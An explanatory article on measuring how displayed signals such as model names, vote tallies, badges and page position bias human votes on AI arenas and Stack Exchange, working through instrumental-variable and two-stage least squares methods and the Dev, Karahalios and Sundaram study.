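# Instrumental-variable estimates of how displayed signals bias human votes on AI models

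## What voters see and why votes can mislead

A preference vote is a person's recorded choice of the better of two or more responses, or an up- or down-vote on a single response. Question-and-answer websites have long used such votes to sort answers, and AI developers now use them to compare models. An arena is a public platform that ranks AI models using votes from users who compare two models' responses. The best-known, Arena, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes its design, reports about 240,000 votes in the first nine months. By mid-2026 the total had passed 82 million, as the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months*.

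Voters judge a response, but they may also react to what they see around it, such as its author's name, the votes it already has or its place on the page. Ordinary voting records mix the two influences, although people who use these votes generally read them as judgments of the responses. One way to separate the influences is to use an instrumental variable, which changes what the voter sees around the response and affects the vote in no other way. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) applied this method to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

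Votes on AI models are used both to rank models and to train them. Arena turns the votes into one score per model and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. It also passes some of its users' feedback to model developers to help them build better models, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Developers can use votes to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a response and can then guide the training of other models. Arena has trained a reward model on its own votes and uses it in place of human voters in a scoring method called AutoEval.

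Votes collected to rank models can also influence how developers train them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that makers of proprietary models had better access to arena data than open-source developers, and that this allowed overfitting to the arena. In April 2025 LMArena stated that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced. A bias in the votes can therefore distort training as well as rankings, because a developer who trains on the votes also trains on the bias. If voters favoured a famous company's name, a reward model given only the text of the responses can still learn to reward the phrases that company's models tend to use.

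### Signals beside the response

A displayed signal is information shown beside a response but not part of it. Quality is how good a voter would judge the response to be if no displayed signal were present. Nobody observes quality directly. Because quality depends on voters' judgment rather than the truth, a confident wrong answer that convinces an unaided reader counts as high quality.

Dev and colleagues studied three displayed signals: reputation, earlier votes and position. On Stack Exchange, each answer shows its author's reputation score and badges, which come mainly from votes on the author's past posts. A reader unsure about an answer on English grammar may upvote it because its author has three gold badges. In an AI comparison, the name of the model or its maker acts as a similar signal. A user who sees a famous company's name above one response and an unknown name above the other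 may prefer the famous company's response before reading either.

Stack Exchange also shows an answer's score, upvotes minus downvotes, next to the text, and a reader may trust an answer at +40 more readily than the same answer at zero. The AI counterpart would be a line under a response such as "72% of users preferred this", or a leaderboard rank beside the model's name. Stack Exchange lists answers one below another, and answers in higher positions get more attention. Two AI responses often appear side by side, and a user may read the left one first and judge the right one against it.

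Stack Exchange sites sort answers by vote total by default, so an answer with more votes also appears higher on the page. This makes it hard to tell from the voting record whether an answer's existing votes or its position attracted the next vote.

Voters can reasonably use these signals. Dev and colleagues describe them as shortcuts to a quick decision, and an author's record does carry some information about the next answer. Adding up the votes is a problem, though, because the usual case for trusting a crowd's average depends on its members judging independently. If a thousand voters rely on the same badge, their errors go in the same direction, and averaging does not remove them.

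### A battle on Arena

Arena calls its anonymous comparison a battle. Together, the 2024 paper and Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, which the company updated in November 2026, give the following sequence for text:

1. The user types a prompt. Arena sets no topics or questions.
2. Arena samples two models and sends the prompt to both.
3. Two responses appear without the models' names.
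4. The user votes for one of them, or declares a tie or both bad. A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair.
5. Arena reveals both names. If the user carries on in the same chat, it samples a new pair for the next response.

Arena thus hides a model's reputation until the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes cast after the reveal and votes in Side by Side mode, where users pick the models and see their names. Companies can also test unreleased models under codenames. Some users try to identify a model by asking who it is, and Arena filters those conversations out. They made up under 4% of all votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The filter cannot detect regular users who recognise a model by its style without asking.

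Voters usually see no earlier votes, because each comparison uses a prompt the voter has just written and two new responses. Arena's video comparisons were an exception for a time. They ran on the chat service Discord, where people other than the prompt's author could vote on the same pair, and the models' names appeared after two votes. Arena counted only votes cast before the names appeared, and by March 2026 it had restricted voting to the prompt's author.

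Position remains a signal because one response has to go on the left, but a platform can randomise it. In a 2024 version of Chatbot Arena's interface code, the program picked two models and then drew a random 0 or 1 to decide which went left. Neither the help page nor the FAQ explains how the site assigns sides today, so random assignment in 2026 is only a fair presumption.

The conversation so far can also affect a vote. In notes on a July 2025 data release, Arena defined a vote's evaluation order as its position within one continuous session. After a vote with a winner, both new models receive the winning response as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the previous response from its own side. The first vote therefore determines which responses the new models receive before the second vote, and the user casts that second vote having just learned the names of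 the previous two models.

A newer kind of battle departs further from the clean design. Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of direct chats, in which the user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly sampled models, and these votes have counted since 12 May 2026. Arena found that they favour the left-hand model and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. It now corrects for both biases when it computes scores in its text, vision, search and document arenas. The same-organisation advantage could arise without any displayed signal, because the user may like that company's style or a model may continue more smoothly from text written by a related model. Arena can correct its rankings without knowing the cause, but anyone estimating the effect of a name has to separate it from these other explanations.

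Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a different arena design, in which a comparison interrupts an ongoing chat and one of the two responses comes from the model the user was already talking to. The models' names stay hidden. Users can skip a comparison only before they see either response, a rule Scale AI adopted to reduce bias.

### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a single number. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

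P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.4 the gap is 0.8 and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69, so A should win about 69 of every 100 battles that have a winner. In practice the calculation runs backwards: the software looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Ties need a convention. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of one public set of Arena votes, codes a tie as half a win and "both bad" as a loss. Some models also appear in more battles than others, and Arena reweights the votes to compensate, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains.

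The formula helps show why position and reputation need different defences. Suppose appearing on the left gives any response an advantage of 0.2. Model A then beats B 73% of the time from the left and 65% of the time from the right. If a coin flip decides which model appears on the left, A's overall rate is 68.8%, almost exactly the 69% it would have without the bias. Some individual votes still go to the wrong response, but neither model benefits systematically.

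A name is different because it stays with the model in every battle. If an arena displays names, and one of two equally good models has a name that adds 0.8 to its score, that model wins 69% of the time, just as a better model would. Its fitted score is the sum of its quality and its name's effect. More votes make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't separate the two parts.

### The same response, with and without the signal

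A signal biases votes if it causes people to vote differently on the same response. V(1) is the vote a response would get with the signal displayed, and V(0) is the vote it would get without the signal. The bias due to the signal is the average of V(1) − V(0) over the responses and voters being studied.

Dev and colleagues define their biases through comparisons of this kind. If two users with different reputations post "identical" answers, reputation bias means that the answer from the user with the higher reputation collects more upvotes. For the bias from earlier votes, the identical answers start with different vote totals. A response cannot be shown without a position, so for position bias the comparison is between two places on the page.

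Nobody can observe both V(1) and V(0) for the same voter and the same response, because someone who has read an answer under a gold badge cannot go back and read it for the first time without one. An experimenter can get around this problem by showing the badge to a random half of the voters and comparing the halves, but a researcher who has only a site's logs cannot assign badges at random.

The counterfactual also separates displayed signals from features of the response itself, such as length and formatting. Removing a badge leaves the answer unchanged, whereas cutting a response from 600 words to 200 produces a different response, which may well be worse. LMSYS (2024), the research group that originally ran Chatbot Arena, adjusted its scores for response length and for the number of headers and lists, calling such features possible confounders. It acknowledged that what counts as a confounder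 is partly a matter of interpretation. Under the definition of quality used here, formatting is part of quality. If voters like bullet points when no signal is present, responses with bullet points are better in their eyes. There may be good reasons to remove that preference from a ranking, but it is not a bias from what the screen displays around the response.

### Why a plain regression gives the wrong answer

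The simplest way to measure reputation bias from logs is to check whether answers by authors with higher reputation get more votes. The standard tool is ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted votes. The line's slope is the average difference in votes associated with one more unit of reputation. It equals the effect of reputation only if nothing else that affects votes also varies with reputation.

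The signal and the vote usually share a cause, such as the author's ability. Able authors write better answers, which earn votes, and those votes also build the author's reputation. A shared cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes the correlation between signal and vote differ from the signal's effect. In an invented example with 80 answers, a badge adds exactly 2 votes to any answer, and high ability adds 6.

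| Author's ability (not in the logs) | Badge on display | Number of answers | Votes per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | No | 30 | 4 |
| Low | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| High | No | 10 | 10 |
| High | Yes | 30 | 12 |

Among authors of equal ability, a badge adds 2 votes to an answer. A researcher cannot make that comparison from the logs, because they don't include ability. In the logs, the 40 answers with a badge average 10.5 votes and the 40 without average 5.5, so the OLS slope is 5. The extra 3 votes come from ability. Able authors get 6 more votes per answer than other authors with the same badge status, and their share is three quarters among answers with a badge and one quarter among those without. Half of 6 votes is 3. A log ten times as long with the same proportions would also give a slope of 5.

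The same arithmetic would apply to an arena that displayed names. A company with skilled engineers tends to have both a strong reputation and strong models, so a regression of votes on the name's fame would count part of the effect of the engineers' work as an effect of the name.

In this example OLS overstates the effect, but it can also understate it, depending on how the omitted causes relate to the signal. Dev and colleagues estimated that, on Stack Exchange, OLS understated the effect of reputation and overstated the effect of early votes. A researcher therefore cannot correct an OLS estimate simply by lowering it.

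Adding ability to the regression is also hard. The natural stand-in is the author's average score on past answers, but earlier voters saw badges too, so that average already contains some of the bias under study. The researcher needs something that affects how many badges an author has but is unrelated to how well the author writes.

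## How an instrument separates a signal's effect from quality

An instrumental variable, or instrument, can meet that need. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) dates the method to the 1920s and illustrates it with a fish market. Supply and demand set price and sales together, so a plain regression of sales on price does not show how buyers respond to a higher price. Storms at sea can serve as an instrument because they reduce the catch and raise the price without giving buyers another reason to want less fish. At the Fulton fish market, the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher after stormy weather, and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives about −1.1, so buyers take roughly 1.1% less fish when the price rises by 1%.

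### Showing names to half the voters

Suppose an arena runs 10,000 battles between a famous company's model and a little-known one, with a different voter in each. A coin flip decides whether each voter sees the models' names before voting. A name can sway only a voter who notices it, and some voters recognise a model without seeing its name. So right after the vote, the arena asks which response came from the famous model and accepts "don't know".

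When names appear, 80% of voters know which model is which. When names are hidden, 20% still guess it from the style of the responses. The famous model wins 56% of battles with names and 53% without. Three letters describe each battle:

- Z is the instrument: 1 if the names appeared, 0 if they did not.
- S is the signal as the voter received it: 1 if the voter knew which model was which, 0 otherwise.
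- V is the vote: 1 for the famous model, 0 for the other. The example has no ties.

Comparing voters who knew the names with voters who did not would misestimate the effect of knowing them. If the famous model wins 61% of votes in the first group and 48% in the second, OLS would estimate the effect at 13 percentage points. But the first group includes regulars who recognise the famous model's style, and many of them may recognise it because they like it. Their taste raises both S and V, just as an author's ability raises both badges and votes.

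### The three conditions

Relevance means that the instrument changes the signal. In the example, showing the names raises the share of voters who know them from 0.2 to 0.8. The instrument's effect on the signal, here 0.6, is called the first stage. A researcher can test relevance directly because the data contain both Z and S.

Exchangeability means that the instrument and the vote share no causes. The coin flip ensures this, apart from chance differences between the halves. If the arena had instead shown names only in its phone app, exchangeability could fail. Phone users might write shorter prompts, and the famous model might do better on short prompts, so device would affect both Z and V. A researcher can adjust for a shared cause recorded in the logs, such as device, but not for an unrecorded one. Comparing the two groups' past behaviour may expose a problem but cannot prove that none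 exists.

The exclusion restriction requires the instrument to affect the vote only through the signal under study. Random assignment does not guarantee this. *Canonical Research Designs IV* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) gives the example of the Vietnam-era draft lottery, whose numbers researchers have used as an instrument for military service. The numbers were random, but a man with an unlucky number might stay in school or flee to Canada to avoid the draft, and either choice could change his later life even if he never served. In the arena, the names might appear with company logos. A bright logo could draw a voter's eye to the famous model's response even if the voter had never heard of the company, and that effect would bypass S.

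Data can sometimes show that the exclusion restriction is false, but cannot show that it is true. Imbens gives one check for yes-or-no outcomes. If all the assumptions hold, the instrument cannot change the outcome by more than it changes the treatment. The example passes because 0.03 is far below 0.6, but it would also pass if the logo's effect were one point. Dev and colleagues treat relevance as the only condition a researcher can verify, and defend the other two by argument.

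### Dividing one difference by another

A simple model of the vote is

V = α + βS + U

β is the effect of knowing the names, which the researcher wants to estimate. U is everything else that affects the vote, including the quality of the two responses and the voter's taste, and α is a constant chosen so that U averages zero. OLS gives a biased estimate of β because S and U are correlated.

Write E[V | Z = 1] for the average vote when names appear and E[V | Z = 0] for the average when they don't. Averaging the model within each half gives

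E[V | Z = 1] = α + β × E[S | Z = 1] + E[U | Z = 1]

E[V | Z = 0] = α + β × E[S | Z = 0] + E[U | Z = 0]

Exchangeability makes the two averages of U equal. The exclusion restriction keeps Z itself out of the equation. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes α and U, quality included, without anyone having measured quality:

E[V | Z = 1] − E[V | Z = 0] = β × (E[S | Z = 1] − E[S | Z = 0])

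The left side is the reduced form, the effect of the instrument on the vote. The bracket on the right is the first stage. Relevance ensures that the bracket is not zero, so the researcher can divide by it:

β = (0.56 − 0.53) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05

This ratio is the Wald estimate. Knowing the names raises the famous model's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, compared with the 13 that OLS would give. The reduced-form estimate of 3 points understates the effect of knowing the names because the display affected only some voters' knowledge of them.

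The division also enlarges the sampling error. With 5,000 voters in each half, the reduced-form estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to about 0.017. If the display had changed the share of voters who know by only 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.10, too large to detect an effect of 0.05.

### Two-stage least squares

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) reaches the same answer by regression and extends to cases that a single ratio cannot handle. The first regression predicts the signal from the instrument:

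S = π₀ + π₁Z + e

π₀ is the share of voters who know the names when they are hidden, π₁ is the first stage, and e is whatever the instrument does not explain. In the example the prediction, written Ŝ, is 0.2 + 0.6Z. Every voter who saw names gets the value 0.8 and every other voter gets 0.2, whatever that voter actually knew. The prediction therefore contains no trace of individual taste.

The second regression fits the vote to Ŝ. Its slope is the covariance of V and Ŝ, a measure of how far the two move together, divided by the variance of Ŝ, a measure of its spread. Because Ŝ is π₁Z plus a constant,

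Cov(V, Ŝ) / Var(Ŝ) = π₁Cov(V, Z) / (π₁²Var(Z)) = [Cov(V, Z) / Var(Z)] / π₁

The term in square brackets is the reduced form, the slope from regressing V on Z. The result is again 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. The fitted win rate is 53% at Ŝ = 0.2 and 56% at Ŝ = 0.8, a slope of 5 percentage points over the full scale from 0 to 1.

The regression form lets a researcher add controls. Suppose the arena showed names to 70% of phone users and 50% of desktop users. The device would then be a shared cause of Z and V, and the researcher would include it in both regressions. The first regression can also combine several instruments into one prediction. A researcher who runs the two regressions by hand gets the right slope but the wrong standard errors, because the second regression computes its residuals using Ŝ instead of S. Standard software corrects this.

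### When the instrument has an effect of its own

Suppose the logos do attract votes. The model gains a term, γZ, where γ is the direct effect of the instrument:

V = α + βS + γZ + U

The reduced form is now βπ₁ + γ. Dividing by the first stage gives

Wald estimate = β + γ/π₁

The error is the direct effect divided by the first stage. If γ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 / 0.6, or 0.017. A third of the estimated 0.05 would then come from the logos, and the effect of knowing the names would be 0.033. With a first stage of 0.1, the same direct effect would add 0.10 to the estimate, twice the effect the researcher hoped to measure. Dev and colleagues give this magnification as one reason to look for strong instruments, meaning those that correlate strongly with the signal.

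As with OLS, collecting more votes does not reduce the bias. With a million battles, the standard error falls to about 0.002, but the logos still bias the estimate by 0.017. A researcher who can defend a limit on γ can at least report how large the bias might be.

What counts as a direct effect depends on how broadly the researcher defines the signal. If S is knowledge of the names, then loyalty to a company, dislike of its owner and trust in its engineers are all ways that knowledge changes the vote, and none violates the exclusion restriction. If S is the voter's belief about how capable the model is, loyalty and dislike become direct effects and violate the restriction. In *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, Vilfort and Zhang (2023) study designs of this kind, which use random assignment of information as an instrument for beliefs, and warn that information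 may also affect actions through emotional responses. The broad definition is safer for measuring bias, but it does not explain why the name attracts votes.

### Whose votes the estimate describes

The simple model gives every voter the same β, but real voters differ, and only some of them learned anything from the display. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, sort people by how they would respond to each value of the instrument. Always-takers receive the treatment either way, never-takers never receive it, compliers receive it only when the instrument encourages it, and defiers do the opposite. In the arena, an always-taker recognises the famous model by its style, a never-taker ignores the header, and a complier knows the names only if they are displayed.

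The following invented breakdown produces all the figures in the example.

| Voters | Share of voters | Famous model wins, names hidden | Famous model wins, names shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know the names either way | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Know the names only if shown | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Do not know the names either way | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| All voters | 100% | 53% | 56% |

The display does not change what voters in the top and third rows know, so their votes stay the same. Only the 60% in the middle row contribute to the reduced form. Their votes move by 5 points, so the reduced form is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and dividing it by 0.6 recovers the average effect on this group. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved the general result and named the quantity the local average treatment effect.

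Their proof also assumes monotonicity, which means that the instrument must push everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, that rules out any voter who would know the names when they are hidden but not when they are shown. This is easy to believe when the names appear as a plain label. Imbens and Angrist give an example where monotonicity is doubtful. A programme assigns applicants at random to one of two officials, and the official who admits more people overall may still reject some whom the other would admit.

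If defiers exist, the estimate subtracts their effect. Suppose 65% of voters were compliers with an effect of 0.05 and 5% were defiers with an effect of 0.20. The first stage would still be 0.6, but the estimate would be (0.65 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.20) / 0.6, or 0.0375, which is below the effect in either group. For this reason, de Chaisemartin (2017) calls defiers "a much more serious concern". Imbens notes that the problem is small when there are few defiers compared with compliers.

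A researcher cannot identify individual compliers, because a voter who saw the names and knew them might have guessed them anyway. But a formula of Abadie's, which Goldsmith-Pinkham sets out, gives the compliers' averages. In the example, 47% of voters who saw names both knew them and chose the famous model, against 14% of voters who did not see names. Dividing the difference, 0.33, by the first stage of 0.6 gives 55%, the share of compliers who choose the famous model when they know the names. The same calculation for voters who did not know the names gives 50%, the compliers' share when they do not know them. The first stage within a subgroup also shows how common that subgroup is among compliers. If it is 0.75 among new users, then new users are 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 times as common among compliers as among all voters.

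Researchers disagree about whether this group is worth caring about. The economist Deaton, quoted by Imbens, found it "hard to make any sense of the LATE", and Pearl asked whether researchers chose compliers out of interest or mathematical convenience. Imbens replies that the method is a second best. Doctors can still learn something from a medical trial that enrolled only men, provided its report says so. Researchers who want the effect for all voters can compute bounds on it. In the example, nobody observes how voters in the top row would vote without knowing the names, or how voters in the third row would vote knowing them. If each of those two win rates could be anything from 0 to 100%, the average effect for all voters would lie between −12 and +28 points.

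The complaint matters less for an arena, because the right estimate depends on the decision. An arena deciding whether to hide names needs the reduced form, which shows that the famous model would lose 3 points if names were hidden. This estimate requires neither monotonicity nor the exclusion restriction. The Wald estimate measures how strongly a name sways a voter who learns it. It does not cover regulars who always recognise the models, and they may cast a large share of an arena's votes.

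Imbens also recommends judging the exclusion restriction separately for each group. In a trial that sent doctors letters encouraging flu vaccination, a patient who would have been vaccinated anyway might still benefit if the letter prompted the doctor to give other advice. In the arena, a regular voter who was already fairly sure of the models' names becomes certain when they appear, and may vote differently even though S stays at 1. Goldsmith-Pinkham reproduces a version of the error formula by Angrist and colleagues that covers direct effects confined to people outside the complier group. If a direct effect of 0.01 applied only to the 40% of voters in the top and third rows, the error would be 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.007.

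Fixed groups are a simplification, since a voter may recognise a model in one battle but not in the next. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) replaces these groups with probabilities and shows that 2SLS weights each person by their contribution to the first stage. With a coin-flip instrument, a voter whose chance of knowing the names rises from 30% to 90% counts three times as much as one whose chance rises from 50% to 70%. If every voter's chance rose from 20% to 80%, the estimate would reflect all voters equally.

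These weights can pull the estimate down. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) reports that information often changes beliefs most among people whose decisions depend least on them. People who care about a fact have often looked it up already. On an arena, voters who care a lot about which company made a model may be the ones who have learned to recognise the model, in which case 0.05 would understate the average effect of a name.

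### Graded signals and yes-or-no votes

Voters can be more or less sure of a model's name, but the example coded this knowledge as yes or no. *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments* (Andresen and Huber, 2021) shows that such coding can break the exclusion restriction. Suppose the arena recorded each voter's confidence and set S to 1 only when it was above 90%. A voter whose confidence rises from 40% to 80% when names appear may well vote differently, but S stays at 0, so the change affects the reduced form but not the first stage. If such voters add 0.003 to the famous model's win rate, the estimate rises by 0.003 / 0.6, or 0.005, as it would with a direct effect of 0.003.

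The researcher can keep the graded scale instead. Angrist and Imbens show in *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects in models* that 2SLS then estimates a weighted average of the effects of one-step increases, with more weight on the steps that the instrument moves more people across. The response doesn't have to be linear, but the average doesn't show its shape. If an instrument mostly moves authors from no gold badges to one, we learn little about the effect of a tenth badge.

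The vote is also a yes-or-no variable, which a linear model treats as a number. The model's fitted values are probabilities, so β is a difference in percentage points. With one yes-or-no instrument and no controls, assuming a straight line is harmless, because a straight line always fits two averages exactly. But extrapolating from the model can produce impossible predictions. If each gold badge added 5 percentage points to a 50% chance of an upvote, an author with twelve badges would have a predicted chance of 110%.

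A percentage-point effect also depends on how evenly matched the models are. The compliers' shift from 50% to 55% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.2. Adding the same 0.2 to the score of a model that already wins 90% of its battles raises its win rate only to 91.7%. An estimate of 0.05 from one pair of models therefore does not apply to other pairs, and a regression that pools many pairs gives an average over the pairs the arena happened to run. Inserting Ŝ into a logistic regression, the nonlinear model behind Bradley–Terry scores, does not generally solve this, because the derivation relies on linear relationships to cancel π₁.

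### Two signals at once

Pages often change several signals together. For example, the switch that shows names might also show a tally such as "72% of users preferred this". If the switch raises the share of voters who know the names by 0.6 and the share who notice the tally by 0.3, the reduced form is 0.6β₁ + 0.3β₂, where β₁ is the effect of knowing the names and β₂ is the effect of noticing the tally. The reduced form alone cannot determine both effects, because a value of 0.054 could come from a name effect of 0.09 and no tally effect, or from a tally effect of 0.18 and no name effect.

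A second instrument helps only if it moves the signals in different proportions from the first. For example, a switch that raises knowledge of the names by 0.4 and awareness of the tally by 0.2 has the reduced form 0.4β₁ + 0.2β₂. This is always two thirds of the first instrument's reduced form, 0.6β₁ + 0.3β₂, so it adds no information.

Now suppose the arena separates the two displays. Switch A shows only the names and raises knowledge of them by 0.6. Switch B shows only the tally. It raises awareness of the tally by 0.7, and because some voters infer that the more popular model is the famous one, it also raises knowledge of the names by 0.1. Suppose the reduced forms are 0.03 for A and 0.061 for B:

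0.6β₁ = 0.03, so β₁ = 0.05

0.1β₁ + 0.7β₂ = 0.061, so β₂ = (0.061 − 0.005) / 0.7 = 0.08

2SLS solves both equations together by predicting each signal from both instruments. Dividing B's reduced form by 0.7 instead would give 0.087, which includes some of the name's effect.

Differences between voters complicate this solution. *2SLS with Multiple Treatments* (Bhuller and Sigstad, 2022) shows that the estimate for one treatment can include part of another's effect, and can even be negative when the treatment helps everyone. Ruling this out requires a version of monotonicity and a condition called "no cross effects", which means that when the researcher holds the predicted value of one signal fixed, the predicted value of the other does not, on average, push any voter towards or away from the first signal. The arena would break this condition if regulars inferred the names from the tally and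 newcomers did not, and a single figure of 0.1 would then describe neither group.

A name and a tally shown together may also affect voters by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, so there are four states to compare: neither signal, the name only, the tally only, and both. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023) analyses two interacting treatments with two instruments and finds that estimates can mix the separate effects, some with negative weights. An arena can randomize the two displays independently and compare all four groups, but which of the displayed signals a voter notices still depends on the voter.

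Monotonicity is harder to satisfy when a single signal has several instruments. Suppose an arena randomises whether a model's name appears in the header and whether it appears below the response. Some voters read only the header and others look only below. Moving the name from the header to below the response informs the second group but leaves the first uninformed, which violates monotonicity. *The Causal Interpretation of Two-Stage Least Squares with Multiple Instrumental Variables* proves that with more than one instrument, the usual monotonicity condition can hold only if people respond in effectively the same way, and it develops a weaker replacement.

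## The Stack Exchange study

Dev and colleagues could not randomise what readers saw, as one could in the imaginary arena, so they looked for instruments in Stack Exchange's own records. According to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Votes as Social Judgement* (2020), the work grew out of an earlier study in which the group found that people who joined a Stack Exchange site late wrote fewer answers per month than early joiners, and that the gap widened as the site grew. The researchers wondered whether newcomers were giving up because voters undervalued their answers.

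The researchers could have experimented on an imitation of the site. In a class that discussed the study with its first author, the professor doubted that a simulation would capture how users really react, according to the class notes (University of Illinois, *Discussion on 04-03-2020*, 2020).

### Three sites and 1.9 million answers

Stack Exchange used to publish its users' contributions every quarter, after removing private data. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists the contents, which include posts, users, votes, comments and badges. Dev and colleagues used the copy available in September 2017. They preferred it to Reddit's public data because it was complete and because the same rules govern every Stack Exchange site. Stack Exchange users also try to reach a correct answer, whereas Reddit users often just want a discussion.

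| Site | Category | Users | Questions | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Culture | 169,037 | 87,679 | 210,338 |
| Math | Science | 356,699 | 822,059 | 1,160,697 |
| Superuser | Technology | 547,175 | 356,866 | 529,214 |

English and Math had the most answers in their categories. Superuser had the second most in technology, after the programming site Stack Overflow, which the researchers left out because it was so much larger than the others. They also wanted sites that differed in how subjectively answers are judged, and judging an answer about English usage is more subjective than judging a proof. They analysed each site separately.

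The researchers computed 41 variables describing the site, the question, the answer and its author. The files do not show what was on the screen when each person voted, so the researchers reconstructed the displayed signals from dates and running totals.

### An instrument for reputation

In the reputation model, the outcome is an answer's score. The signal is the author's reputation just before posting the answer, which Dev and colleagues measured in five ways: the total score of past questions and answers, the total score of past answers alone, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze badges. The confounder is the author's ability. The researchers considered two possible instruments, both known to build reputation.

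The researchers considered using a user's activity as an instrument for reputation, measured by number of posts, number of answers and time since the user's first post. They rejected all three measures because people may learn from practice. A user who has already written 500 answers may write a better one next time, so activity could raise votes through answer quality as well as through reputation.

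The other was the popularity of the questions the author had answered before. Suppose Alice and Bob write equally well and have each answered 20 questions, but the questions Alice answered attracted 100,000 readers and Bob's attracted 5,000. More people had the chance to vote for Alice's answers, so she has more badges. If the difference in readership was luck, any extra votes she gets on her next answer come from her reputation. The researchers measured popularity by the earlier questions' total views, favourites, score, comments and answers, which gave them five instruments.

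Alice may also tend to answer popular questions. Her next answer would then attract more readers and votes regardless of her badges. Dev and colleagues therefore controlled for the same five measures of popularity on the current question. One of the main doubts about the instruments is whether these controls are enough.

The researchers ran a separate model for each measure of reputation, with and without controls, using all five instruments together and then each one alone. That makes 60 instrumental-variable (IV) models per site, all estimated with two-stage least squares (2SLS), and each has an ordinary least squares (OLS) model for comparison.

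Before running the regressions, the researchers transformed the variables:

L(x) = sign(x) × log(|x| + 1)

Answers can have scores of zero or below, where an ordinary logarithm is undefined. Under this formula a score of 7 becomes log 8, a score of 0 stays at 0, and a score of −7 becomes −log 8. The coefficients then describe proportional changes. On English the IV coefficient for gold badges is 0.382. An author's first gold badge doubles the badge count plus one, from 1 to 2, so it multiplies the answer's score plus one by 2 to the power 0.382, or 1.30. This raises a score of +4 to about +5.5. The author's tenth gold badge would raise the same score only to about +4.2. This decline follows from the formula, so it is not evidence that voters stop noticing extra badges.

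### The reputation estimates

The study is also a chapter of the first author's dissertation, *Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms* (Dev, 2021). The following estimates come from the dissertation and use all five instruments and all the controls.

| Signal | English OLS | English IV | Math OLS | Math IV | Superuser OLS | Superuser IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
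| Gold badges | 0.195 | 0.382 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.337 |
| Silver badges | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| Bronze badges | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.131 |
| Score of past posts | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Score of past answers | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The IV estimate for gold badges is 2.0 times the OLS estimate on English, 1.6 times on Math and 2.2 times on Superuser, hence the paper's headline claim that OLS understates the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. For the English answer at +4, the first gold badge accounts for about 0.7 of a vote under OLS and 1.5 votes under IV. For the other signals the two methods mostly agree, though the IV estimate for the score of past posts is slightly lower.

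The factor depends heavily on the choice of instruments. When the researchers used each of five instruments alone on English, with its matching control, the gold-badge estimates ranged from 0.448 for comments on past questions to 0.794 for views. These are 2.4 to 3.6 times the corresponding OLS estimates, and all exceed the combined model's 0.382. The published margins of about ±0.01 cover only sampling error, and the estimates differ between instruments by many times that amount.

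Dev and colleagues describe the effect as high for gold badges, moderate for silver and low for bronze, which they say fits the rarity of each kind. Gold has the largest effect on every site, but in the models with all the instruments and controls, bronze has a larger coefficient than silver on English and Math.

They also conclude that badges influence voters more than the reputation score, perhaps because voters find badges more prestigious. But their coefficients measure the response to a proportional change, and reputation scores vary far more than badge counts. On the English site, raising an author's reputation from 10 to 10,000 multiplies an answer's score plus one by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for a first gold badge. The larger coefficient for gold badges therefore does not mean that they account for more of the votes.

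A second difficulty is that the study estimates the effect of one signal at a time, although a popular old question raises Alice's score and all three badge counts together. With a single instrument, the reduced form is the same whichever signal the researcher puts in the model, and only the first stage differs. On English, using past views alone and no controls, the estimate is 0.089 for the score of past posts and 0.712 for gold badges. The gold-badge estimate is eight times as large because, on the transformed scale, past views move the score eight times as much as they move the gold-badge count. It would still be 0.712 if voters looked only at the score. The estimates may therefore show that reputation as a whole attracts votes, but they cannot show which part of it does.

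The gold-badge result is surprising because differences in ability should by themselves make OLS overstate the effect, yet the IV estimate is twice as large as the OLS estimate. The IV estimate may include the effects of the score and the other badges, errors in the reconstructed badge counts may be lowering the OLS estimate, or the instruments may be affecting votes in some other way.

### Separating earlier votes from position

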